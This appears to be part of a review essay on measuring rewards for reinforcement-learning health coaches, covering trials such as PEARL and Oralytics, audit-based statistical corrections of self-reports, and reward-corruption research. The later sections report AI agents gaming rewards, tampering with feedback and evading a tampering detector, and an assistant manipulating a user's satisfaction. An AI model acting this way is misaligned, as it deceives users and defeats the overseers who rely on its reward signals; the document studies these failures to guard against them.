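Everyone walked more, including people who received no nudges. The useful comparison is therefore how much more the reinforcement learning group improved than the others. The regression estimates, with standard errors in brackets, were:

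| Reinforcement learning compared with | Extra daily steps, month 1 | Extra daily steps, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 296 (80) | 210 (84) |
| Random nudges | 218 (79) | 147 (83) |
| Nudges based on the entry survey | 238 (78) | 135 (82) |

The comparison with random nudges is the best test of the algorithm's learning, because both groups received the same number of messages from the same library. In month 1, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was about 64 to 372 steps, which is good evidence that the algorithm had learned something useful. By month 2 it was about −15 to 309, so the advantage may have disappeared.

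That matters because month 2 was the trial's main endpoint. The trial had four prespecified primary comparisons, including reinforcement learning against random nudges and against survey-based nudges, and none was statistically significant. The 210-step advantage over the control group was significant, but it wasn't one of the four. It was also small, just under 4% of what people walked before the study.

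Lee and colleagues suggest that the benefit faded because the reward covered only the next 24 hours, so the algorithm was not rewarded for keeping people interested. The Oralytics penalty is meant to fix that kind of problem, but it would have made little difference in PEARL, where the algorithm had to send a nudge every day and could only choose which one.

Despite its modest results, PEARL weakens the argument that only self-reports are practical to collect by the thousand. The 1,993 people analysed in its reinforcement learning group could have supplied almost 120,000 daily step counts without answering a question. When people already own the sensor, each extra measurement adds almost no work or expense.

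PEARL also found that survey-based nudges, which the app chose to match what people said stopped them from exercising, did no better than random ones. This suggests that people's answers were a poor guide to which messages would work, but it doesn't test self-reports as a reward, since the rules for that group never changed.

The other warning comes from the exit survey, which asked people to rate how well the nudges had been customized. In the reinforcement learning group, 37% gave a favourable rating. Among control group respondents, who had received no study nudges, 11% also gave a favourable rating and 49% said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family. Some may have been thinking of Fitbit's ordinary reminders, which continued throughout the trial, but a coach that used these ratings as its reward would still have been credited for messages it hadn't sent.

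### Opening a bottle is not swallowing a pill

A sensor can record brushing and walking fairly directly, but with medicines it usually records something that happens just before the person takes them. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports on REINFORCE, a trial that combined electronic pill bottles with text messages chosen by an algorithm. An earlier version of the PEARL paper, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), summarises REINFORCE's design. The trial followed 60 people with poorly controlled diabetes for six months and measured the fraction of their pills they took.

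The REINFORCE texts varied in tone (positive, negative or neutral) and in whether they gave a reminder or information. They could also mention how many days the patient had taken their medicine in the past week, refer to loved ones, and include a question for reflection. The control group received no texts, so comparing the groups can't separate the benefit of the learning from the benefit of receiving texts.

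An electronic pill bottle can overcount or undercount doses. A patient may open it and then decide against taking the pill. Another may move a week's supply into an organiser on Sunday, so the bottle logs one opening during a week of perfect adherence. These errors probably come mostly from habits that don't change with the wording of a text message. If so, they shrink the measured differences between messages but don't change their ranking.

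Some messages could still affect the error. A patient who gets a text mentioning how many days they took their medicine learns that somebody is counting. If they want to avoid both the pill and the disapproval, they have a reason to open the bottle and close it without taking one. That would raise *f* for that message and not for the others, which is also the problem with self-reports. It is probably less common here, because the patient has to keep up the pretence every day.

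People do sometimes fake evidence of their behaviour. Rand and colleagues (1992) and Simmons and colleagues (2000) describe patients in an inhaler trial who emptied their devices before clinic visits to make it look as if they had been using them. Judging adherence by how much medicine was left would have overstated how much these patients used their inhalers.

A device that records the time of each puff makes this harder to hide. Suppose a doctor prescribes six puffs a day, or 42 a week. A patient takes two a day from Monday to Friday and none on Saturday, then sprays the remaining 32 into the air on Sunday before a Monday appointment. The weekly total is 42, which looks like perfect adherence. If the coach counts no more than six puffs a day, the total falls to 16, or 38% of the prescribed amount. The patient actually took 10, or 24%. A daily cap removes most of the benefit of emptying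 the device, much as the Oralytics cap removes the benefit of brushing for eight minutes. It doesn't help against someone who sprays six puffs into the air every day.

### Devices left in a drawer

A more ordinary problem is that people stop using the sensor. PEARL's analysis included only people who had recorded at least 500 steps on at least seven days in each month, a rough sign that they were wearing the device. This rule excluded 1,511 people, and another 1,522 withdrew. After these losses and the removal of people who turned out not to meet the entry criteria, 57% of those randomized remained. The missing data were not a random selection, and the share remaining ranged from 55% in the control group to 59% in the reinforcement learning group.

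The threshold also allows a subtler error. Suppose someone takes 6,000 steps a day and wears the wristband for 90% of them. If a morning nudge reminds them to put it on earlier, and they now wear it for 93%, the device records 180 more steps although the person walked no further. That is nearly the whole difference between reinforcement learning and no nudges in month 2. PEARL had no direct measure of wear time, so it can't rule this out. The comparison with random nudges is safer because any daily message might remind people to wear the device, though some messages may be better reminders than others.

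A toothbrush that records brushing has a similar weakness. A missed session scores 0, but so would a session with an ordinary toothbrush on a weekend away. In the Oralytics trial, 56% of the half-day windows contained a recorded brushing session. Most of the other windows were probably real misses, but the recordings don't show how many.

Missing data also affected which behaviour the Oralytics team could reward. The toothbrush can estimate how evenly someone brushes different areas of the mouth, which would have been useful in the quality score. But the measurement needs a Bluetooth connection and works only if the person stands near the docking station. It was missing about 18% of the time in pilot sessions, so Trella and colleagues left it out. As a result, someone who spends two minutes on their front teeth can earn the same score as someone who cleans their whole mouth.

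The team depended on an outside system for its sensor data too and, according to *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, had no control over how that system captured brushing. Its automatic checks therefore tested whether the data arrived and had the right format. Such checks would catch an empty field but not a toothbrush that consistently recorded 90 seconds as 60. A constant error would do little harm to the ranking, but if the manufacturer changed its software halfway through a trial, the coach could treat the change in readings as an improvement in brushing.

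### Privacy and reach

Sensors also collect more than a coach needs. A client who answers "yes, I brushed" reveals one fact, and can choose not to. The Oralytics toothbrush recorded the time of every session and uploaded it to a company's server when the participant put the brush back on its charger. Gullapalli and colleagues could use those records to model each person's routine and how it changed over the weeks. This was useful for timing prompts, but someone with the same records can also infer when a person gets up, goes to bed and perhaps spends a night away from home. Step counts recorded day and night raise the same concern.

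Developers can collect less data by having the phone calculate the reward and send only that number. Oralytics would then need to transmit a quality score twice a day instead of a log of sessions. But the team would lose the information it later used to discover that its prompts were late, and would find it harder to spot a faulty sensor.

Cost also determines who gets a coach. PEARL was cheap because its participants had already bought a Fitbit. They were also volunteers, and 86% of those analysed were women. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people without the money or digital skills for a wearable may respond differently. Oralytics avoided relying on people who already owned a device by giving all 79 participants a toothbrush, but doing this in a public health programme would be expensive.

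Phones can measure some behaviour without a wristband. The DIAMANTE trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, used a phone app to count the steps of people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, many of them recruited through public clinics in San Francisco. But a phone counts steps only when someone carries it, so it doesn't record a walk around the house if it's left on a table.

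Sensors can't measure every behaviour, so designers may also be tempted to choose one because they can measure it. A coach for people with back pain could promote steps when a particular client needs rest, stretching or a calmer response to pain. Rewarding the wrong behaviour, even when it is measured well, can do more harm than relying on noisy reports of the right one.

The client may also have to report the measurement to the coach. Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022), in *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, tested AI-CBT, which used reinforcement learning to adjust cognitive behavioural therapy for 278 patients with chronic pain. Patients wore a pedometer and reported its step count by phone, and the algorithm learned from the numbers they reported.

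People who read their step count from a pedometer don't have to remember how far they walked or decide what counts as a walk. They can still round 3,700 up to 4,000 or inflate the number after a bad day, but the pedometer records a figure that somebody could check.

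## The case for correcting reports with occasional checks

Checking every step count that clients read off a pedometer would cost about as much as using connected sensors throughout. Designers can instead collect reports from everyone and objectively measure what a small random sample of clients did. They can then use the average error in that sample to correct the remaining reports.

Occasional checks can correct reports when *s* and *f* differ between messages, which is when raw reports are unreliable. Epidemiologists have long corrected imperfect tests and questionnaires this way. Since 2023, machine-learning researchers have developed similar methods for datasets with many cheap labels from an AI model and a few reliable ones from people. Most of the evidence comes from those two fields, so the case for using this approach in coaching is partly inference.

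### Drawing the sample

Every client answers the check-in question as usual. The software then picks, say, one in 50 check-ins at random, and the team measures what those clients did. The team could lend them a step counter, test their blood for the medicine, test their breath for carbon monoxide from smoking, or ask for a photograph of the pills they have left.

The measurement has to cover the same behaviour and period as the question. A breath test mostly detects smoking within the past day, so it can't check an answer about the whole week. A photograph shows how many pills are gone, but neither it nor an electronic bottle cap proves that anyone swallowed them. The correction methods treat the measurement as the truth, so any error in it passes into the corrected reward.

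Clients who know about an audit before they answer may report more carefully than usual, which would make everyone's reports look more accurate than they are. With a breath test or a pill photograph, the software can choose whom to audit after clients have answered. A loaned step counter has to arrive before the walk, so the client knows about the audit in advance.

If the team chooses which clients to audit at random, the audited reports will differ from the rest only by chance. They won't be typical if staff audit the clients they suspect or if clients volunteer. The team also needs audits for each message or coach it wants to compare, because the reporting error may differ between them.

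### Three ways to use the audits

Suppose a team compares two coaches, A and B, and collects 10,000 reports and 200 audits for each. The figures are invented, and the audit counts are the ones to expect on average:

| | Coach A | Coach B |
|---|---|---|
| True adherence (*p*) | 50% | 40% |
| Sensitivity of reports (*s*) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| False-positive rate of reports (*f*) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Reported adherence | 57.5% | 68% |
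| Audited clients who walked | 100, of whom 95 said so | 80, of whom 76 said so |
| Audited clients who didn't walk | 100, of whom 20 said they had | 120, of whom 60 said they had |

Coach B's clients walk less but report more walks, so a team that relied on raw reports would choose coach B.

**Misclassification correction** comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It takes the formula for the expected report, *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*, and solves it for *p*:

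*p* = (mean report − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

The audits give *s* and *f*. The result is (0.575 − 0.20)/0.75, or 50%, for coach A and (0.68 − 0.50)/0.45, or 40%, for coach B. Both are correct, so the team would now choose coach A.

The team has to estimate the error rates separately for each coach. If it pooled the audits, it would find that 80 of the 220 clients who didn't walk said they had, so *f* would be 0.36 for both coaches. The formula would then give 36% for coach A and 54% for coach B, so the worse coach would still score higher.

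Dividing by *s* − *f* also magnifies any error in the inputs. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 225 pregnant people in East Africa took a rapid HIV test and 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study had put the test's sensitivity at 0.941 and its false-positive rate at 0.031. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV. The formula can also give impossible answers. If coach B's reported adherence fell to 45% while the estimate of *f* stayed at 0.50, the corrected figure would be −11%.

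**Regression calibration** uses the audited check-ins to predict behaviour from the report and its context, such as the message, the day and the client's history. The team then applies the prediction to every check-in and uses it as the label:

label = estimated probability of the behaviour, given the report and context

Of the 115 audited clients who told coach A "yes", 95 had walked, so each "yes" to coach A is labeled 0.83. Of the 136 who told coach B "yes", 76 had walked, so each "yes" to coach B is labeled 0.56. A "no" to either coach is labeled about 0.06. Averaging these labels over all the reports gives an estimated walking rate of 50% for coach A's clients and 40% for coach B's.

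This method can handle answers other than yes and no. With enough audits, "mostly, yes" could have its own value instead of counting as a full "yes", and a coach could calibrate the Delft team's effort scores if it had another measure of effort. According to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, regression calibration is the most widely used correction in nutritional epidemiology, where researchers often have to rely on what people say they eat. The review warns that the method's assumptions must hold. For a coach, the main one is that the context includes whatever changes the meaning of a "yes". If the prediction ignored which coach the client had, every "yes" would be worth 0.68, and the estimates would be 42% for coach A and 48% for coach B.

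**The difference estimator** combines the reports from everyone with the errors found in the audits. Write *R* for the report, *Y* for the measured behaviour and *w* for a weight the team chooses:

estimate = *w* × (mean of *R* over everyone) + (audited mean of *Y* − *wR*)

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this idea in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine a model's predictions with a small set of real measurements. Here the client's report takes the place of the prediction. For coach B with *w* = 1, the mean report is 0.68. In the audits, the mean of behaviour minus report is 0.40 − 0.68 = −0.28, so the corrected estimate is 0.68 − 0.28 = 0.40, or 40%.

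Rearranging the formula shows why it works even when the reports are poor:

estimate = (audited mean of *Y*) + *w* × (mean of *R* over everyone − audited mean of *R*)

With random auditing, the audited mean of *Y* is already an unbiased estimate of adherence. The bracket after *w* is zero on average because the audited reports are a random sample of all the reports. This holds even if clients answer by tossing a coin, so inaccurate reports can't bias the result.

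Good reports make the estimate more precise by correcting for chance in who gets audited. If the audits happen to include too many people who said "yes", they probably also include too many who walked, so the formula lowers the estimate. If the reports are uninformative, the adjustment only adds noise, so *w* should be close to zero. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) shows how to choose *w* from the data. When there are many more reports than audits, the best *w* is close to the difference in walking rates between people who said "yes" and people who said "no", which is 0.77 for coach A and 0.50 for coach B.

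### How much the reports add to the audits

All three methods recover 50% and 40% on average, but they differ in precision. With *N* reports and *n* audits, the squared standard error of the difference estimator is

variance(*Y*)/*N* + (1/*n* − 1/*N*) × variance(*Y* − *wR*)

For coach A with *w* = 1, that is 0.25/10,000 + (1/200 − 1/10,000) × 0.119, or 0.00061, which gives a standard error of 2.47 percentage points. The other figures below, also in percentage points, come from the same formula or from the variance formula in Edwards and colleagues:

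| Method | Coach A | Coach B | Difference between coaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 3.54 | 3.46 | 4.95 |
| Misclassification correction | 3.11 | 6.54 | 7.24 |
| Difference estimator, *w* = 1 | 2.47 | 3.48 | 4.26 |
| Difference estimator, best *w* | 2.33 | 3.06 | 3.85 |

The true difference is 10 points. The chance of ranking the coaches wrongly is about 2% with the audits alone, 8% with misclassification correction and 0.5% with the best *w*.

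Misclassification correction does worse than ignoring the reports. It uses the audits only to estimate *s* and *f*, although they also show directly how many people walked. If the team knew *s* and *f* exactly, the standard error of the difference would fall to 1.2 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a team could in principle reuse one system's estimated error rates for another if the rates stay the same. Coaches A and B have different error rates, so this wouldn't work for them.

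Regression calibration isn't in the table because, with yes-or-no reports, it is about as precise as the difference estimator with the best *w*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this is the best precision available in large samples without further assumptions. They also tested the methods on people's choices between answers from pairs of chatbots, with two language models acting as judges and predicting those choices. They used 10% of the human choices to correct the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% confidence intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the best *w*, 0.35 to 0.44 with *w* = 1, and 0.76 to 0.96 with misclassification correction. In some comparisons, none of the uncorrected intervals from 1,000 random splits of the data contained the true rate. The judges' *s* − *f* ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, so even the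 best was only about as informative as coach B's clients.

Poor reports add little precision to the audits. With the best *w*, coach A's 10,000 reports make its 200 audits as precise as about 460 audits without reports. Coach B's 10,000 reports make its 200 audits as precise as only about 256, and an unlimited number of reports would raise that figure only to 258. If coach A's clients had been more candid, with *f* = 0.05, its reports would have made its 200 audits as precise as about 970.

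Reports can still save a useful amount of money if audits are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference, the team would need about 380 audits per coach without reports and about 230 with them.

If A and B were two messages, a coach that used Thompson sampling with the corrected figures and the standard errors from the last row of the table would pick the better one more than 99% of the time.

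*Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar learner, which applies the difference estimator to each option and picks the option with the highest plausible average. If the true and predicted rewards follow a joint normal distribution, the predictions help whenever they correlate with the true rewards, however biased they are. But this learner observes the true reward after every choice. A coach that observed it only by auditing 2% of check-ins would learn much more slowly.

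### Training a reward model on reports and audits

No team could afford 200 audits for every wording a language model might produce. To train a reward model, it can instead correct the label for each conversation and let the model find patterns across them:

corrected label = *wR* + (*A*/*π*)(*Y* − *wR*)

*A* is 1 if the team audited the conversation and 0 if it didn't, and *π* is the probability of an audit. Dividing by *π* is inverse-probability weighting, which lets each audited conversation also represent similar ones that nobody checked.

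With *w* = 1 and *π* = 0.02, an unaudited "yes" gets a label of 1. An audited "yes" from someone who stayed at home gets 1 + 50 × (0 − 1), or −49. That is far too low for a single walk, but it offsets the labels of about 49 other clients who also stayed at home, were not audited, and kept a 1 that should be 0. The labels are therefore right on average, so training a model to minimize squared error on them has the same target as training it on the true labels.

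The same correction works for other training losses. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) gives the general form. The team computes the usual loss on every proxy label. For each audited case, it then subtracts the loss on the proxy label from the loss on the true label, multiplies the difference by 1/*π*, and adds the result to the total.

Labels as extreme as −49 make training noisy. Replacing *wR* with the calibrated prediction reduces the noise somewhat. A "yes" to coach B then starts at 0.56, and an audit changes it to about 23 if the client walked and −27 if they didn't. But the team needs the audits both to fit the prediction and to measure its errors, and a prediction looks too accurate on the data used to fit it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) avoids this by rotating the data, so that each audit tests a prediction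 fitted on other audits. This gave more precise results than permanently reserving some of the labelled data for fitting.

A different approach corrects each report with the misclassification formula, (*R* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). For coach A, a "yes" becomes 1.07 and a "no" becomes −0.27. For coach B, they become 1.11 and −1.11. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) uses error rates this way to correct the rewards software agents get from an AI judge, which decides whether a task succeeded.

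It is hard to know *s* and *f* for each conversation. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to estimate them. This model adjusts its estimates until the corrected noisy labels, taken together with their text, resemble a small set of clean labels as closely as possible. The reward model then trains on a loss that accounts for the estimated errors.

The team tested this on three datasets of ratings for chatbot answers. They kept 5% of the labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that depended on the answer. The table shows *R*², the share of variation in the clean test labels that the reward model predicted. A negative value means the model did worse than always guessing the average.

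| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, no correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all cases | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate error rates for each case | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Separate error rates did better, as one would expect from the case of the two coaches. However, the single rate in this test also had to cover both false positives and false negatives, which made it easy to beat. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found a similar problem in training language models directly. Corrections that assumed the same error rates for every question did not significantly improve results when the errors depended on the question.

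More reports can't make up for a shortage of audits in training either. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that if a method removes all bias, the number of trusted labels sets a lower limit on the noise in each training step, except in special cases. Their own method accepts some bias in return for less noise. Applied to a simple average, it amounts to

estimate = *a* × (difference estimate) + (1 − *a*) × (mean report)

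where *a* = *b*²/(*b*² + *v*), *b* is the bias of the raw reports and *v* is the squared standard error of the difference estimate. The method outperformed earlier ones in training reward models and language models with up to three billion parameters.

It would help a coach less. Raw reports overstate adherence by 7.5 points for coach A and 28 points for coach B, so *a* would be 0.91 and 0.99, and the reports would barely affect the estimate. If coach A's bias were only one point, *a* would be about 0.16 and the reports would determine most of the estimate. But with 200 audits, the standard error of the bias is about 2.4 points, so the team couldn't reliably distinguish a one-point bias from a five-point bias.

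The audited conversations may also come from a different coach, such as an earlier pilot. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) handles the equivalent problem for chatbots with another weight. If the new coach sends a certain message 30% of the time and the pilot sent it 10% of the time, each audit of that message counts three times. This corrects the mix of messages, but it doesn't help if clients now answer the same message differently.

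Results from training with few trusted labels are encouraging. In *DeDPO* (2026), image generators trained on corrected AI labels matched or beat those trained entirely on human labels. *MemReward* (2026) predicted the missing rewards when only 20% of the true ones were available, and a small language model reached 96.6% of the score it achieved with all of them. It scored 5.38 points higher than with the partial labels alone. However, most of that improvement didn't depend on the predictions being right, since flipping half of them at random, which made them no better than chance, lowered the average score by only 1.01 points.

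These experiments used simulated errors or the mistakes of AI models. An AI judge's errors probably depend mostly on the text it is given, but a client's errors also depend on things the conversation may not reveal, such as embarrassment about a skipped walk or how much they want the coach's approval. A reward model for coaching may therefore need more audits to learn where reports go wrong.

### Choosing whom to audit

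The team can audit some check-ins more often than others. For coach B, a "no" is nearly always true, while a "yes" is true only 56% of the time, so auditing a "yes" usually reveals more. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) make the probability of measuring each case proportional to the expected size of its prediction error. Weighting each measured case by the inverse of that probability then keeps the estimate unbiased.

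For coach B, this rule makes a "yes" about twice as likely to be audited as a "no". Of 200 audits, about 163 would go to the 6,800 clients who said "yes" and 37 to the 3,200 who said "no", compared with 136 and 64 under random selection. The weights are needed because a plain average of these audits would put coach B's adherence at 47% instead of 40%.

The benefit is small here, with the standard error falling from 3.06 to 2.94 points. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* similarly found that, when waist circumference stood in for abdominal fat, choosing people from particular groups or from the extremes added little over random sampling. Gains can be larger when context helps identify doubtful reports. Zrnic and Candès report that their method can need over 80% fewer labels than classical methods, though that figure includes the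 benefit of having predictions at all.

A bad guess about where the errors are can make the estimate less precise than one from random audits alone. Suppose the team trusts a "yes" from coach B's clients, so it audits 166 people who said "no" and only 34 who said "yes". Each of those 34 then represents 200 people, and the standard error rises to 5.8 points, compared with 3.5 points for 200 random audits and no reports. Li and colleagues found the same problem in a survey of presidential approval, where a model with poor estimates of its own uncertainty did worse than random sampling.

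To fix this, they mix the targeted rule with random selection, choosing the mixture according to how well the uncertainty estimates seem to work. In the coach B example, an even mixture brings the standard error back down to 3.7 points. A new coach has little data on where its clients misreport, so its team would do well to start with random audits and target them gradually.

A learning coach could also decide when it needs a measurement. *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (2025) describes an agent that requests the true reward only when it is unsure of its prediction or of which action is best. The agent performed about as well as one that always saw the reward, using as few as 20% of the rewards. An audit rate of 20% would be demanding for a coach. The coach would also have to record the probability of each request so that the team could calculate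 the weights.

### When clients refuse an audit

Clients can decline to take a breath test or photograph their pills, and the ones who decline may differ from the rest. The damage depends on why they refuse. The table shows what each method would estimate for coach B, whose true adherence is 40%, under three patterns of refusal:

| Who refuses | Audits alone | Misclassification correction | Regression calibration |
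|---|---|---|---|
| Half of those who said "yes" | 32% | 61% | 40% |
| Half of those who didn't walk | 57% | 40% | 53% |
| Half of those who said "yes" but didn't walk | 47% | 56% | 51% |

Regression calibration still works under the first pattern because refusals don't change how often a "yes" is true. Misclassification correction still works under the second because it measures reporting errors separately among people who walked and people who didn't, so under-representing one group doesn't bias it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found this advantage in an experiment with AI judges. When 30% or 70% of the labelled sample was positive, instead of the true 51%, calibration was off by 14 points and misclassification correction by less than one.

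The third pattern is the most worrying for a coach, since people who have claimed a walk they didn't take have the most reason to avoid a check. None of the methods gives the right answer in this case. If all such people refused, regression calibration would put coach A at 60% and coach B at 70%, and the team would choose the wrong coach again.

Weighting can correct for refusals that depend on characteristics the team has recorded. The team weights each completed audit in proportion to 1 divided by the probability that it selected the client and the client agreed. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 participants refused the test. They tended to be younger, more educated and more likely to report exchanging sex for cash. Edwards and colleagues weighted the others to match the full sample on four such characteristics, which changed the estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

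Combining these weights with regression calibration gives a doubly robust estimate, which is right in large samples if either the model of who agrees or the prediction of behaviour is right. But the third pattern can make both models wrong, because refusal depends on something the team can learn only from a completed audit.

The team could instead count every refusal as a missed walk, much as MiWaves treated missing answers as cannabis use. This gives the correct 40% in the second and third patterns, but only 21% in the first, where more than half of the refusers had walked. The team can see how much the refusals matter by counting them all as missed walks, then all as completed ones. In the third pattern, 30 of coach B's 200 audits are missing, so its audited adherence could be from 40% to 55%. Coach A would be missing only 10, for a range of 50% to 55%. Because the ranges overlap, the team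 can't settle the ranking without persuading more people to take part.

Paying clients to complete an audit, whatever it shows, should reduce refusals, and so should using a one-minute check instead of a clinic visit. The team should also compare refusal rates between coaches. If everyone who had falsely said "yes" refused, coach A would have 20 refusals in 200 requests and coach B would have 60, a difference that would give the team reason to distrust coach B's higher score.

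## The case for keeping the coach away from the measurement

Audits estimate how far a coach's messages have distorted its score, but they don't stop the distortion, so the team has to keep auditing. Another approach is to separate the coach from the measurement, so that the coach can raise its score only by changing what the client does.

The argument for keeping the coach away from the measurement applies to sensors as well as self-reports, because a coach's message can also lead people to open a pill bottle without taking a pill, or to wear a step counter for longer without walking further.

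### How clinical trials separate treatment from assessment

In a well-run trial, someone other than the person delivering the treatment measures whether it worked, ideally without knowing which treatment the patient received. This is because a therapist who has spent three months helping someone wants to see a good result, and the patient may not want to disappoint the therapist. An AI coach that asks "did you take the walk?" and learns from the answer is both delivering the treatment and taking the measurement.

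Even an independent assessor can affect the result, because people react to being measured. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, present 14 recommendations on this problem from a British project called MERIT (Measurement Reactions in Trials). Experts drew them up after reviewing the evidence. Some concern the planning and analysis of trials in general, but these apply directly to a coach:

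| MERIT recommendation | What it would mean for an AI coach |
|---|---|
| Use identical measurement in every arm | Send all clients the same questions, on the same schedule and from the same sender, whichever version of the coach they have |
| Avoid overlap between measurement and intervention | Don't use the coach's own check-ins as the outcome |
| Consider withholding measured values | Use a step counter without a display to assess the outcome |
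| Consider how participants may use measurement for their own aims | Expect some clients to exaggerate to make a good impression |
| Use routine records where possible | Take blood pressure from clinic visits that would happen anyway |
| Limit the burden of measurement | Ask only some clients the extra questions about how the coaching works |

French and colleagues also list trial features that suggest a higher risk of bias, and an ordinary coaching check-in has many of them. It relies on self-report, repeats the same question, asks about a behaviour for which one answer is socially approved, and measures the client against a goal.

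In trials of health apps, often only the app's users answer questions along the way. Miles, Elbourne and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, cite reviews in which asking about a health behaviour changed it by about 0.09 standard deviations. Complex behaviour-change programmes often achieve 0.20 to 0.30, so the questions alone could account for 30% to 45% of such an apparent effect. If a coach's daily check-ins get people walking, the team should count that as a benefit of the coach, but it needs to measure walking in the same way for everyone.

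French and colleagues think this kind of bias is often small enough to ignore in a trial. It may matter more for a learning coach. A trial uses its measurements to estimate one effect, while a coach uses them thousands of times to decide what to say next, and a small bias can push those decisions in the same direction every time.

### Rewards that an agent can corrupt

Machine-learning researchers approached the problem by asking what a system can learn when its reward may be wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward from the one the agent observes:

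observed reward = *C*<sub>*state*</sub>(true reward)

The corruption function *C* can differ from one state to another. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that no agent can reliably do well without some limit on the possible errors in its reward. For any world, there is another in which good outcomes are bad and errors in the reward hide the reversal, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. A strategy that does well in one must do badly in the other. A coach has a milder version of this problem. When a message gets 62% yeses, the coach can't tell from the yeses alone whether the message produced more walks or only more claims of walks.

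An agent needs information from another source, because reasoning more carefully about the same data doesn't solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues also studied an agent that tries to maximize the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it. That agent could still do almost as badly as possible, even in simple environments with only two corrupt states.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent finds out how good a state is only by being in it, so if the state inflates its own reward, the agent has nothing to check the figure against. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state from other states. If at most *q* states give false readings, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2*q* states, because most of the readings must then be correct.

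A questionnaire independent of the coach is meant to provide reliable reports of adherence. But the proof assumes that errors depend on where clients report, not on what they are reporting. Clients who are embarrassed about a skipped walk may hide it from both the clinic and the coach, so both would record the same wrong answer.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupling into a practical training method. Its motivating example, an assistant that regularly asks users how satisfied they are, is close to a coach. Such an assistant could learn to make users easier to satisfy. In the paper's method, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, then learns only from the rating. If the action it carried out adds five points to every rating, the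 increase doesn't favour any of the actions it might have asked about, so on average it doesn't affect the update.

They tested this in a 3D game in which agents collected apples and could also interfere with the blocks that recorded their feedback:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
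| Supervisor's approval, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Supervisor's approval, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval rows are for the better of the two algorithms tested. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The detector failed because the agent learned to tamper without setting it off. A random blood test would be harder for a coach to evade than a detector of this kind, so the result is weak evidence against audits.

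Decoupling is hard to apply to adherence because it requires feedback on a message the coach didn't send. A client can say whether they walked after the message they received, but not whether they would have walked after a different one. The client or a clinician could give an opinion of the unsent message, but then the coach would learn from opinions instead of behaviour. The method also assumes that an action distorts all ratings equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when an action raises its own rating, as when a coach persuades a client that the kind of plan it usually recommends is the best.

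A more recent method, *MONA* (2025), also relies on approval. It trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its next action, which includes an overseer's judgement of the action's long-term value but doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. A clinician might approve a suggestion to walk at lunchtime, for example, and the coach would get no extra credit if the client later reported doing it. The coach would have no reason to influence the client's report, but it also couldn't discover that the clinician was wrong. Such mistakes are likely, since in Google's PEARL trial, nudges matched to people's stated barriers did no better than random ones.

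A coach can also change what the client wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her, and she ends up truly satisfied. She would honestly give the assistant a good rating even if an independent researcher asked her.

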